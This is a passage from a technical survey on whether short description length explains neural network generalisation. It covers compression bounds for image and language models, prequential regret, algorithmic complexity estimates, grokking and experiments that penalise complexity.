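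### Training transformers to have short descriptions

Instead of relying on a norm, we can train a network to minimise its description length. Choosing a code for the weights is difficult because most codes can exploit only some kinds of regularity. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) look for codes that can exploit every kind in the limit. They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if, as the transformer gets more layers and a longer context, the shortest message becomes as short as any program allows, up to a constant.

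The proof that such codes exist uses a transformer built to simulate a universal computer. The program is stored in extra tokens placed before the input, and the other weights form an interpreter that does not depend on the program. A suitable code then describes the whole network in about as many bits as the program, plus a constant for the interpreter. The layers must share weights, or the description would grow with the number of layers.

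This construction isn't practical for training, so Shaw and colleagues also designed a code that works with gradient descent. It describes the weights using a mixture of several bell curves with adjustable positions and widths. Weights that cluster tightly around a few common values take few bits. As in the bits-back argument, uncertain weights also take fewer bits. Shaw and colleagues proved that this code is asymptotically optimal too.

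They tested it by training transformers on parity and then giving them sequences longer than the training sequences. Some networks started from random weights, and another from weights the researchers had constructed by hand to solve the task in general.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
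| Random | Prediction error only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks fitted the training data perfectly. The objective strongly favours the hand-built solution, whose description is about 3,200 times shorter, but training from random weights did not find it. Shaw and colleagues found a possible reason in a simpler experiment, where the mixture collapsed into a single wide bell curve, so the weights had no common values to cluster around.

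This is one small task, and parity is unusually hard for networks to learn. But it shows that we may learn little about training from a theorem about the best possible network, because a penalty can correctly favour a short program that gradient descent never reaches.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies Bayesian learning in models where many settings of the weights compute the same function. It measures complexity by volume. Let V(ε) be the share of weight space in which the average loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

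V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Apart from the logarithmic factor, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify weights that are good enough.

Suppose the loss is w² for a single weight w. It is below 0.01 when w is between −0.1 and 0.1, and below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the region by a factor of 10, or 100^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If d weights each add a term like this, λ = d/2. A weight whose term is w⁴ adds only 1/4, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. A network with ten million weights can therefore have a λ far below five million. The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to weight settings near those of one trained network.

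Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this coefficient into a description length. A sender divides the model's possible distributions into small regions and gives shorter codewords to those that fill more of weight space. With n examples, the best tolerance is about 1/n. The message is then longer than one based on the true distribution by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

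plus a bounded term. For a million examples, the first term is about 10,000 bits if λ is 500, and about 100 million bits if λ is five million. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly.

Urdshals and colleagues then compressed Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights, saved at different stages of training. They stored the weights with fewer bits, or simplified them in other ways, until the loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by using fewer bits per weight, the relationship was close to linear for much of training.

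Nobody knows the true λ of such large models, so this result is also a useful check on the method for estimating it. But both measurements depend on how much the weights can change before the loss rises, so we should expect them to correlate. The correlation does not show that either predicts generalisation.

### From volume to program length

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) tries to connect volume in weight space with Solomonoff induction. He considers a learner that starts with a uniform distribution over the weights and updates it by Bayes' rule. Over N examples, this learner's expected total loss exceeds that of any single network w* by at most C + Nε bits. Here C is log2 of the ratio of the total volume of weight space to the volume of the weights that give log-probabilities within ε of those of w* on every possible input.

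The proof resembles the one for Solomonoff's mixture, except that it keeps a region of weights instead of a single program. If the region fills 2^−1000 of weight space and ε is 0.001 bits, the learner's total loss over 100,000 predictions is at most 1,100 bits more than that of w*. The examples need not be independent, so the bound still holds when new inputs differ from the training inputs. But the networks in the region must agree with w* on every input, not just on average over the training distribution, which generally makes the region smaller.

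So far, C is only a code length in the language defined by the network. To relate it to program length, Bushnaq uses the fact that a random string of fixed length is more likely to encode a given short program than a given long one, because the bits after the end of the program can take any value. If a transformer could store a program in some of its weights and ignore the rest, short programs would fill large volumes of weight space for the same reason.

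Bushnaq has not proved that transformers can do this. His conjecture is that C is at most the length of the program plus a constant for simulating the computer. He thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because his definition of a neural network is broad enough to include families of polynomials. He had expected it to hold for any network that can simulate a computer with limited time and memory, such as a transformer that writes out intermediate steps. But it is hard to stop unused weights from interfering with the computation when they can take any value, and his constructions need more than one bit of C for each bit of program. Musat's construction avoids this interference by setting unused weights to exactly zero, which random draws do not ensure.

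Even if the conjecture were proved, the learning coefficient would still differ from Kolmogorov complexity. A network can compute a function without simulating a computer, and some other way of computing it may fill more volume, so program length would give only an upper bound on the learning coefficient. The code length λ log n also grows with the number of examples, whereas K(f) is fixed, so we can compare them only at a stated precision.

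For ordinary networks without loops, the forum commenter points out two further gaps. The argument about free bits works for programs, but it is an open problem whether drawing circuits uniformly, up to some maximum size, favours simple functions in the same way. Even if it does, we would still need to show that random weights in a particular network behave like randomly drawn circuits. The commenter also suspects that many combinations of architecture and prior generalise poorly. If so, a correct proof of generalisation cannot cover all of them and must depend on whatever distinguishes the networks that generalise well.

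## Compression bounds computed for trained networks

We can bound a trained network's generalisation error by finding a short message from which a receiver could rebuild the network, in a code chosen before anyone saw the data, and putting the message's length into the description-length bound. This requires no theorem about the network's weight norm or its volume in weight space. Making the message short enough is hard, because the weights of an ordinary image network take up millions of bits, far too many for a useful bound from 50,000 training images.

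### From bits to a percentage

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, shorten the message by limiting where training can go. For a network with D weights, they draw random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D. The weights are then

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

and training adjusts only the d numbers in w. The receiver can regenerate θ₀ and P with the same random number generator, so the message only has to contain w. In 2018 Chunyuan Li and colleagues had found that networks can still fit their data in such a subspace, and that harder tasks need more dimensions.

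Next, they round each number in w to one of a few levels. Training continues with the rounding in place, so the numbers and the levels adapt to each other. Finally, arithmetic coding gives common levels fewer bits than rare ones. With L levels, the message takes at most about

d × H + L × (16 + log2 d) + 2 bits.

Here H is the average number of bits per coordinate. Each level also needs 16 bits for its value and log2 d bits, rounded up, for how often it occurs.

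For MNIST digits, the best bound came from LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with d = 1,000 and seven levels. H cannot exceed log2 7, or 2.81 bits, so the coordinates take at most 2,807 bits, and the list of levels takes another 182. Identifying the settings that the researchers picked after trying several adds a few more bits. They report a total of 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,100 bits.

MNIST has 60,000 training images. With δ = 0.05, the description-length bound limits the gap to

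√((3,100 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 120,000) ≈ 0.134,

or 13.4 percentage points. Lotfi and colleagues use a sharper PAC-Bayes bound by Olivier Catoni, which takes advantage of a low training error, and get a test error of at most 11.6%. Working backwards from this figure, the compressed network must have misclassified about 4% of its training images.

Most of the compression comes from the subspace. Deleting 98.8% of the weights instead, and coding the rest in the same way, increased the message to 6.5 kilobytes and the bound to 47.9%.

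### Image classifiers since 2017

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with millions of weights. They started from a solution found by SGD and minimised the PAC-Bayes bound to find a large region around it in which networks still classified well. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, deleted and rounded weights with standard compression tools, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks of practical size. The table shows their results and those of Lotfi and colleagues.

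| Year | Data | Compressed size | Bound on the test error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MNIST, two classes | none (uses a region) | 16.1% | 50% |
| 2018 | MNIST | 6.2 KB | 46% | 90% |
| 2018 | ImageNet | 358 KB | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| 2022 | MNIST | 0.38 KB | 11.6% | 90% |
| 2022 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 90% |
| 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 90% |
| 2022 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 99% |
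| 2022 | ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 99.9% |

The 2022 paper does not report test errors alongside its bounds, but ordinary networks have error rates far below those bounds. For example, the ResNet-18 that Geiping and colleagues trained with SGD misclassified 4.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

Part of the difference arises because compression makes the networks less accurate. Working backwards again shows that the compressed CIFAR-10 network must have misclassified about a third of its training images, and the ImageNet one nearly three quarters. The networks that puzzled theorists, by contrast, fitted every training example.

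Zhou and colleagues called their own bounds "far from tight" and estimated what a tight bound would require. If an ImageNet network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy could be compressed to 30 kilobytes, the bound on its error would be about 32%, close to the actual 30%. The compressed ImageNet network of 2022 is not much larger than that, but it fits far less of the training data.

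The bounds are loose, but they change with the data as they should. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every bound rose to 100%, whereas a capacity bound would have stayed the same. Shuffling the pixels removed the advantage of a convolutional network over a fully connected one of the same size. We should expect this if the convolutional network's description was short because the network exploited patterns among neighbouring pixels.

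### Bounds for language models

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is log2(1/p) bits, the same as for Solomonoff's mixture. The bounds above do not apply to this loss, because it has no upper limit and the tokens of a text depend on one another.

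Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the loss by mixing some random guessing into the model's predictions. If the model gives a token probability p and there are V possible tokens, the smoothed probability is (1 − α)p + α/V. For GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens, setting α = 0.1 limits the loss on any token to at most about 19 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to that loss. The bound on the generalisation gap is then the usual square root multiplied by the range of the loss.

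Each document counts as one example, so that the examples are independent. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the message has to be extremely short. The random subspace is therefore combined with low-rank updates, in which the change to a weight matrix is the product of two much thinner matrices.

They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, in this way on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 10.53 on held-out text. The bound is fairly tight, but the model was poor. Its loss corresponds to a typical probability of one in 1,500 for the correct token, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The same network trained normally had a loss of 4.35 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 20, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76.

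*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound in which n is the number of tokens instead of documents. For OpenWebText, n is 9 billion. The paper compares the actual loss on each token with the average loss over all redraws of that token, keeping its context in the training text fixed. The difference is zero on average whatever came before, so Azuma's inequality limits how far the sum of these differences can stray from zero, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples.

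With so many examples, rounding the weights of a trained model is enough. The table gives the bounds for GPT-2 on OpenWebText, and for LLaMA2 models with two bits per weight on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Weights | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
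| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These models can write good text, unlike the models of 2023. But the bounds get worse as the models get larger, even though larger models predict better. The penalty for complexity grows with the square root of the message length, so it is about three times as large for a model with ten times as many weights.

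Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reduced this penalty. They studied compute-optimal models, which reach the lowest loss for a given amount of computation and have about 20 training tokens per weight. Let C be the message length divided by the number of training tokens, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The main term of the earlier bound grows with √C, while the main term of theirs grows with C:

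gap ≤ C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In a typical case with three bits per weight, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, and guessing has a loss of about 11.

The bound improved with model size across the Pythia family of language models, but its two largest terms did not shrink. At a fixed number of bits per weight, the message encoding a compute-optimal model grows in proportion to its training data, so C stays the same.

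### A code that does not count the weights

Compressing a network by rounding its weights uses at least one bit per weight, even when a billion-weight network has seen only a few training examples and learned almost nothing. A prequential code leaves the weights out of the message. It sends each block of data using a model trained on the earlier blocks, and the receiver repeats the training to get the same model. But the message also contains the entire training set, including its unpredictable details. Finzi and colleagues estimated the model's share by subtracting the bits that the finished model would need to encode the data. By this estimate, the information in a compute-optimal model grows only roughly as the square root of its size. However, the subtraction does not produce a decodable message.

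Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, turned the idea into a valid code, using two models called the teacher and the student. The teacher trains on real text, while the student trains only on text that it generates itself. Each step works as follows:

1. A shared random number generator produces a numbered list of candidate texts from the student.
2. The sender uses the teacher to pick one, in such a way that the picks follow the teacher's probabilities, and transmits only its number.
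3. The receiver regenerates that candidate and trains an identical copy of the student on it.

If the teacher and student assign similar probabilities, one of the first candidates will do, and its number is short. If the teacher assigns some kind of text a thousand times the probability that the student does, the sender must search about a thousand candidates, and the number takes about ten bits. On average, a step takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. The receiver does not need the teacher or the real data.

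This code takes about one bit per weight for compute-optimal models, and less as the models grow. With GPT-2's vocabulary, going from three bits per weight to one reduces the two largest terms in Finzi and colleagues' bound from about 1.6 nats to 0.6.

These are the strongest bounds for language models so far. For models of up to a billion weights, they are tighter than the bounds that 4-bit rounding would give even if it did not worsen predictions. In one experiment, models were trained on two billion characters to predict OpenWebText character by character. As the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, the bound on their loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character, compared with 4.56 for guessing among the 96 characters. With compute-optimal amounts of data, the bound on the generalisation gap for the largest of these models was 0.26 nats.

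Nobody has sent a large model this way, because the time needed to find the right candidate grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate the message length from the divergence, which is enough because the bound only requires that a short message exists. The code includes everything the student learned, even what it later forgot, so a shorter code may be possible.

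### What a bound on next-token loss says about abilities

A token-level bound covers new continuations of the contexts in the training text, but not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well by memorising the one that occurred. They also show that the bound reflects more than simple word statistics. The best bound for Markov chains, which predict from counts of short token sequences, was 10.5 bits, compared with about 7.6 for GPT-2 small.

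They also estimated the loss that the bound limits for GPT-2 models of different sizes, and found that it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This supports using next-token loss as a measure, but they tested only a few models. The correlation is also with the loss, not the bound, which ranks the GPT-2 models in the opposite order.

An average over tokens is also a poor measure of any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand instead of nearly 1. Its average loss rises by only 0.001 bits per token, which is far too small a change to show up in any of these bounds. Conversely, the chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the originals because training for dialogue had made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

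When a model generates text, its contexts also include its own earlier output. Finzi and colleagues accept that their bound does not cover the quality of this text, and suggest that bounding the gap in quality between generated and natural text may be more relevant. A guarantee about task success would be closer to what people mean by ability. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to training that rewards a model for answers that can be checked.

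### The compressed network and the original

The guarantee applies to the network that the message describes, which often performs much worse than the network people use. This objection has become weaker for language models, since people do run them with rounded weights. There is also evidence that compression mainly removes memorised details. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some produced by short formulas and some random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models forgot the random sequences much sooner than those produced by formulas.

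For other networks, we would need to extend the guarantee from a simpler surrogate to the original network. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) does this by adding the measured difference in loss between the two, plus a margin for sampling error. The margin contains no penalty for the original's complexity, so it is valid only for data that the original was not trained on, and with such data we could measure the original's error directly.

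In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues left open whether a compressed network's performance can bound the error of the original. Measuring the difference between the two networks on the training data would not be enough to establish such a bound, as Nagarajan and Kolter's noise-memorising classifier illustrates.

### Whether the bounds explain generalisation

Lotfi and colleagues argued in 2022 that compression alone can explain many aspects of generalisation. One objection is that a loose bound can rank networks wrongly. Their own bounds were best for CIFAR-10 networks with only slightly more weights than training images, although larger networks usually predict better. They expected better compression to correct this, and Qiu and colleagues' results support that expectation, since larger models reached the same loss with shorter messages. But the ranking has also depended on the compression method,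 as larger language models had slightly better bounds with low-rank subspaces in 2023 but worse bounds with plain rounding in 2024. A message length is only an upper limit on complexity, so a difference between two bounds may come from the compression method rather than the networks.

Letting the prior depend on some of the data gives much tighter bounds. One trains a network on part of the training set, uses it in place of the random starting weights θ₀, and applies the bound to the rest. This reduced the bound from 58.2% to 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 93.5% to 40.9% for ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues argue that such bounds explain very little. Their best ones used a subspace of dimension zero, so the network learned nothing from the remaining data, and the method amounted to testing on held-out images and adding a small margin. The resulting guarantee is valid, but it doesn't explain why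 the first part of training worked.

The same applies to transfer learning. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%, but the bound explains only the final adjustment to CIFAR-10.

A further objection is that some other property of training could cause both compressibility and good predictions. A correlation between code length and test error, such as the one Yang and colleagues report, cannot rule this out. The bound is stronger evidence, because a short description and a low training error guarantee a low test error whatever caused them. But the bound only accounts for accuracy up to the guaranteed level. On CIFAR-10, it explains why a compressed network gets at least 42% of new images right, but not why ordinary networks get more than 95% right.

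*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* says it is still unclear whether guarantees against overfitting apply to practical networks, and that such guarantees would not explain why networks fit new problems well in the first place. The bounds also assume a short description of the network without explaining why one exists. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the course of training shows that a model's complexity is low but does not explain why.

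## Description length measured against test error

Trained networks usually do far better than their compression bounds guarantee. If description length explains how well they generalise, then among networks that fit the same training data, those with shorter descriptions should make fewer errors on new data. To test this, we need a measure of description length precise enough to tell such networks apart.

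### Sending labels without sending weights

A prequential code is one way to measure description length without sending the network's weights. Suppose a sender transmits the labels of 1,000 images in ten classes to a receiver who already has the images. They agree in advance on a network, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender encodes the first 100 labels by giving each class equal probability. Both sides then train the network on those labels and use its predictions to encode and decode the next block. They repeat this, training on all the labels sent so far, until every label has been sent.

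| Images | Network used | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | none (guessing) | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101 to 200 | trained on the first 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 201 to 400 | trained on the first 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401 to 1,000 | trained on the first 400 | 0.3 | 180 |

The message takes 822 bits, while writing out the labels takes 3,322. The receiver can then train on all 1,000 labels and get the sender's final network. If the labels were random, no network could predict the next block, and the message would almost certainly be no shorter than the written-out labels, however well the final network fitted them.

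Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared this code with a variational code like Hinton and van Camp's. The variational code describes each weight with a bell curve, and training directly minimises the length of the whole message. The table gives the number of bits needed to send the training labels, including any bits needed to describe the network. The figures for compressed weights include only the bits for the weights. Some entries are ranges because the paper gives two sets of figures for the variational code.

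| Code | MNIST, bits | MNIST, test accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits | CIFAR-10, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels written out | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Compressed weights | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22,000 to 24,000 | 95.5% to 98.2% | 89,000 | 61.6% to 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The variational code did much worse than the prequential code, even though its training minimised message length and ordinary training does not. Blier and Ollivier could not explain this. The optimisation may have been poor, or independent bell curves may be a bad description of the uncertainty in a network's weights. Changing the prior made little difference. Variational codes as such are probably not at fault, because the asymptotically optimal code that Shaw and colleagues designed for transformers is also variational.

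The prequential code also has a weakness called the catch-up phenomenon. A large network may overfit badly when it has been trained on only a few images, and its bad predictions make the message longer. The best CIFAR-10 network predicted new labels better than guessing after 1,000 images, but the whole message did not become shorter than the written-out labels until 5,000. A network can therefore have a long prequential code even if the function it finally learns is simple. Switching between several models during transmission reduces this added length.

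### Prequential regret

The 822 bits in the example cover both the labels and what the network learned from them. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues subtract the bits needed to encode the training labels with the final network, and call the difference the prequential regret. If the final network can encode the 1,000 labels in 10 bits, the regret is 812 bits.

They tested whether regret tracks the generalisation gap in 540 training runs on CIFAR-10. The runs covered three depths of residual network, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes. They trained each combination with four random seeds on each of five subsets of 15,000 images. Among the runs that reached a training accuracy above 85%, regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.921 with the gap in loss and 0.917 with the gap in error rate. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights, based on fitting a bell curve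 to them, had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. The 540 runs cover only 27 combinations of settings, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

Another 99 runs on CIFAR-100 varied depth, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The correlations again exceeded 0.9. In three runs the regret was negative, so it could not be a description length. These networks had been trained with very strong weight decay and got fewer than a quarter of their training labels right, so in each run the final network encoded the labels worse than the sequence of earlier networks had.

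Yang and colleagues also prove that, on average, regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code suited to the weights this training procedure tends to produce. The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as would someone inferring them from the weights, the images and the procedure. Nobody can check this assumption for a real network. It may well be false, because changing a single label usually changes the final weights slightly, so the exact weights could identify the labels almost with certainty.

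If the condition failed, it would matter little for networks that fit the training data nearly perfectly. The weights cannot contain more information about the labels than the labels do, and any code for the labels, including the prequential one, needs at least that many bits on average. The full prequential length is therefore an upper limit on the information in the weights about the labels, even without the condition. The condition is needed only to subtract the final training loss, which is small for such networks.

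More seriously, the generalisation guarantee derived from this theorem allows a test error of 100% for a network that fits its training set perfectly, however small the regret is. The guarantee concerns a pool of m + n images divided at random into m training images and n test images, and its code must specify the division as well as the weights. If there are S possible divisions, each gets at most 1/S of the allowed failure probability. But if a classifier is wrong on exactly n images in the pool, the chance that all of them end up in the test set is 1/S, which is more than that division's allowance, so the guarantee cannot exclude it.

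This leaves the correlation as the main evidence, and part of it follows from the definitions. Divided by the number of images, the two quantities are:

regret per image = average loss on each block before training on it − final training loss

gap in loss = average loss on test images − final training loss

Both measures subtract the same number, and both start from a loss on images the network has not yet trained on. The blocks grow steadily, so the loss on half of the images comes from networks already trained on more than 40% of the training set. Regret needs no extra data, as Yang and colleagues emphasise, but every block after the first serves as a test set before it becomes training data.

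Regret contains some additional information because it also depends on how quickly a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the model's share of a prequential code as the area between its loss curve and the level at which the loss settles, so two networks with the same final test loss can have different areas. Comparing regret with the loss on the last block alone would show how much this adds. Until then, the correlation of 0.92 is good evidence that networks which predict well halfway through the data also predict well at the end, but weaker evidence that simplicity is the reason. Blier and Ollivier had already attributed the short prequential codes to good generalisation at each data size.

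### Estimating the complexity of weights during training

A measure computed from the weights alone would avoid this circularity. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, estimate one in four steps:

1. Round every weight to an 8-bit number.
2. Separate the bits into eight layers, with the most significant bit of every weight in the first layer, and so on.
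3. Cut each layer into blocks of 4 × 4 bits.
4. Look up each distinct block in a table of complexities, and add the logarithm of the number of times it occurs.

The table of block complexities comes from running a huge number of very small Turing machines and counting how often each block appears as output. By the coding theorem, common outputs should be simple. The final figure is the estimated complexity of the trained weights divided by that of random weights.

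Fully connected networks with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights became both more accurate and less complex as they trained on more Fashion-MNIST images. The largest network's complexity fell to about 5% of its initial value. In a longer run, complexity rose again when the network began to overfit. Compressing the weights with gzip, a standard compression program, did not reveal these trends.

The results for larger models are less clear. In 100 pretrained image networks, the most significant bits typically had 89% of the complexity of random bits, and the lower bits were as complex as random bits. In Pythia language models with up to a billion weights, the complexity of the most significant bits stayed nearly flat while the loss fell, and dropped only after the loss had levelled off.

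The estimator underestimates the complexity of large random layers because there are only 65,536 possible blocks. A layer of about 2.4 million random bits contains 90% of them. Once all of them have appeared, doubling the size of a random layer doubles its true complexity but adds only one bit to the estimate for each distinct block. The estimate also leaves out the order of the blocks, so nobody could rebuild the weights from it, and it cannot be used in the description-length bound. Adding up the estimates for the eight layers ignores any information the layers share.

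The result also depends on how the weights are rounded. The 89% figure comes from clipping the most extreme 0.1% of weights before rounding. Without clipping, the same networks have a median of 35%, because a few extreme weights stretch the scale and leave most of the others with similar leading bits. The estimate therefore partly measures how the sizes of the weights are distributed, which training can change for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

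### Complexity during grokking

Grokking is useful for testing the connection because the same network memorises and generalises at different times. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on addition, multiplication, subtraction and division modulo 113. Each operation has 12,769 possible equations, and training used 20% or 30% of them.

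Much of the information in a network's weights is noise left over from random initialisation and training. To remove it, DeMoss and colleagues replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations and rounded the numbers as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. They then compressed the result with bzip2. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than the compressed original weights.

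By this measure, complexity rose while the networks memorised the training equations and fell as they began to answer new ones correctly. Networks trained without regularisation also memorised the equations, but their complexity stayed high and they never generalised. The pattern held for several limits on the change in loss. The main experiments used a limit of 1 nat, which is loose because a network almost certain of the right answer could end up giving it a probability of only about 37%.

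The compression method made a large difference. Applying bzip2 to the original weights gave an almost flat line, and rounding alone did not show the rise and fall in some of the networks trained with weight decay. All the resulting generalisation bounds were vacuous. With about 2,550 training equations and a perfect fit, a non-vacuous bound would require a description shorter than about 3,700 bits, which is under half a kilobyte.

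Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found a different order in a fully connected network that learned addition modulo 97. Their complexity estimate started high, because random weights count as complex in their method, and stayed high during memorisation. It fell only once the loss on new equations had reached zero, and then kept falling. If a drop in complexity had caused the generalisation, it should have come first. The network may have learned the general rule while its weights still contained remnants of memorisation, which weight decay then removed.

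*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports that several complexity measures drop together when networks generalise on modular arithmetic. It presents its account of the mechanism as a hypothesis, not a proof about SGD. In all these experiments, the regularisation that produces generalisation also simplifies the weights, so generalisation and simpler weights could occur together even if neither caused the other.

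### Comparing many measures at once

A measure can correlate with test error in one set of networks but not in another. In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying settings such as depth, width, batch size and weight decay. They also compared networks that differed in only one setting, because a single setting can produce a high correlation across the whole collection. If larger batches raise both a measure and the test error, for example, the two will correlate overall even if the measure does not track the effect of depth.

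Several measures based on the size of the weights failed this test, and some ranked networks in the wrong order. Measures of flatness derived from PAC-Bayes bounds were among the best. Flatness is a form of description length according to the bits-back argument, so this result favours some description lengths over others. The study did not test prequential regret. The correlation of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 is for all the settings pooled together.

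In 2023, Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved that no generalisation bound for overparameterised models can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. Their first result covers bounds that depend only on the training set and the trained function, such as those based on margins, weight norms or description length in a fixed code. Suppose a network fits its training set. The function it learned might be the true rule, or it might be right on the training inputs and wrong on half of all others. The bound is the same in both cases, but the true error is 0% in the first and about 50% in the second, so the bound must be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

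Their second result covers bounds that also take the algorithm into account, as regret does by repeating the training on parts of the data. If the algorithm does well on certain kinds of source, no such bound can be close to its true error on every source. For example, suppose a learner always returns a parity function on some subset of 100 input bits, and its 100 training examples are chosen so that exactly one parity function fits each possible set of labels. If the labels come from a randomly chosen parity function, the learner finds it and makes no errors. If they come from coin tosses, the learner fits them just as well but is wrong half the time on new inputs. The training labels look equally random in both cases, and each takes one bit in the prequential code, so the regret is 100 bits either way.

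These theorems rule out a universal measure, but a less general one could still be useful. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, using description length to predict test error involves an assumption about the data, and no measurement of the network can replace that assumption.

### Experiments that lower complexity directly

To show that simplicity causes generalisation, researchers would have to change a network's complexity while holding everything else fixed. Attempts to do this have had mixed results. In Hinton and van Camp's peptide experiment, penalising description length helped only slightly more than ordinary weight decay. Blier and Ollivier's variational training also minimised a description length, but its CIFAR-10 networks were far less accurate than ordinary ones. The variational codes were also longer than the ordinary networks' prequential codes. Because the method failed to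 achieve short descriptions, its poor accuracy is not evidence that short descriptions are harmful.

DeMoss and colleagues penalised the spectral entropy of the weight matrices. A matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and its spectral entropy is low if a few of them dominate. Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4, while one dominant pattern gives an effective rank close to 1. The penalty produced the most compressible networks in the study, but networks trained with weight decay alone also learned the arithmetic, so the extra compression had little room to improve accuracy. The training also included weight decay and random noise on the weights, so the penalty's effect is hard to isolate.

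Ghosh and Motani (2021), in *Network-to-Network Regularization*, tried to simplify the learned function rather than the weights. They trained a large network alongside a smaller one that learned to imitate it, and penalised the large network for outputs that the smaller one could not match. Their measure of complexity, Kolmogorov growth, is based on the smallest class of functions that contains the learned function and can still fit the data. This measure is closer to capacity than to code length, and they could estimate only an upper bound on it.

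The penalty lowered this estimate and raised accuracy. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 51.2% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and from 93.0% to 93.3% with the full training set. The gains were larger when the training labels contained 50% random noise. The table compares the method with standard training and with symmetric cross-entropy, a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels.

| Data with 50% label noise | Standard training | Penalty for complexity | Symmetric cross-entropy |
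|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65.6% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 81.0% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.7% | 54.8% | 49.3% |

Without the penalty, estimated complexity rose as the networks fitted the noisy MNIST labels, and the penalty reduced this rise. Accuracy improved as the penalty became stronger, but on CIFAR-10 it fell again beyond a certain strength. We should expect this if a network can be too simple for its task as well as too complex.

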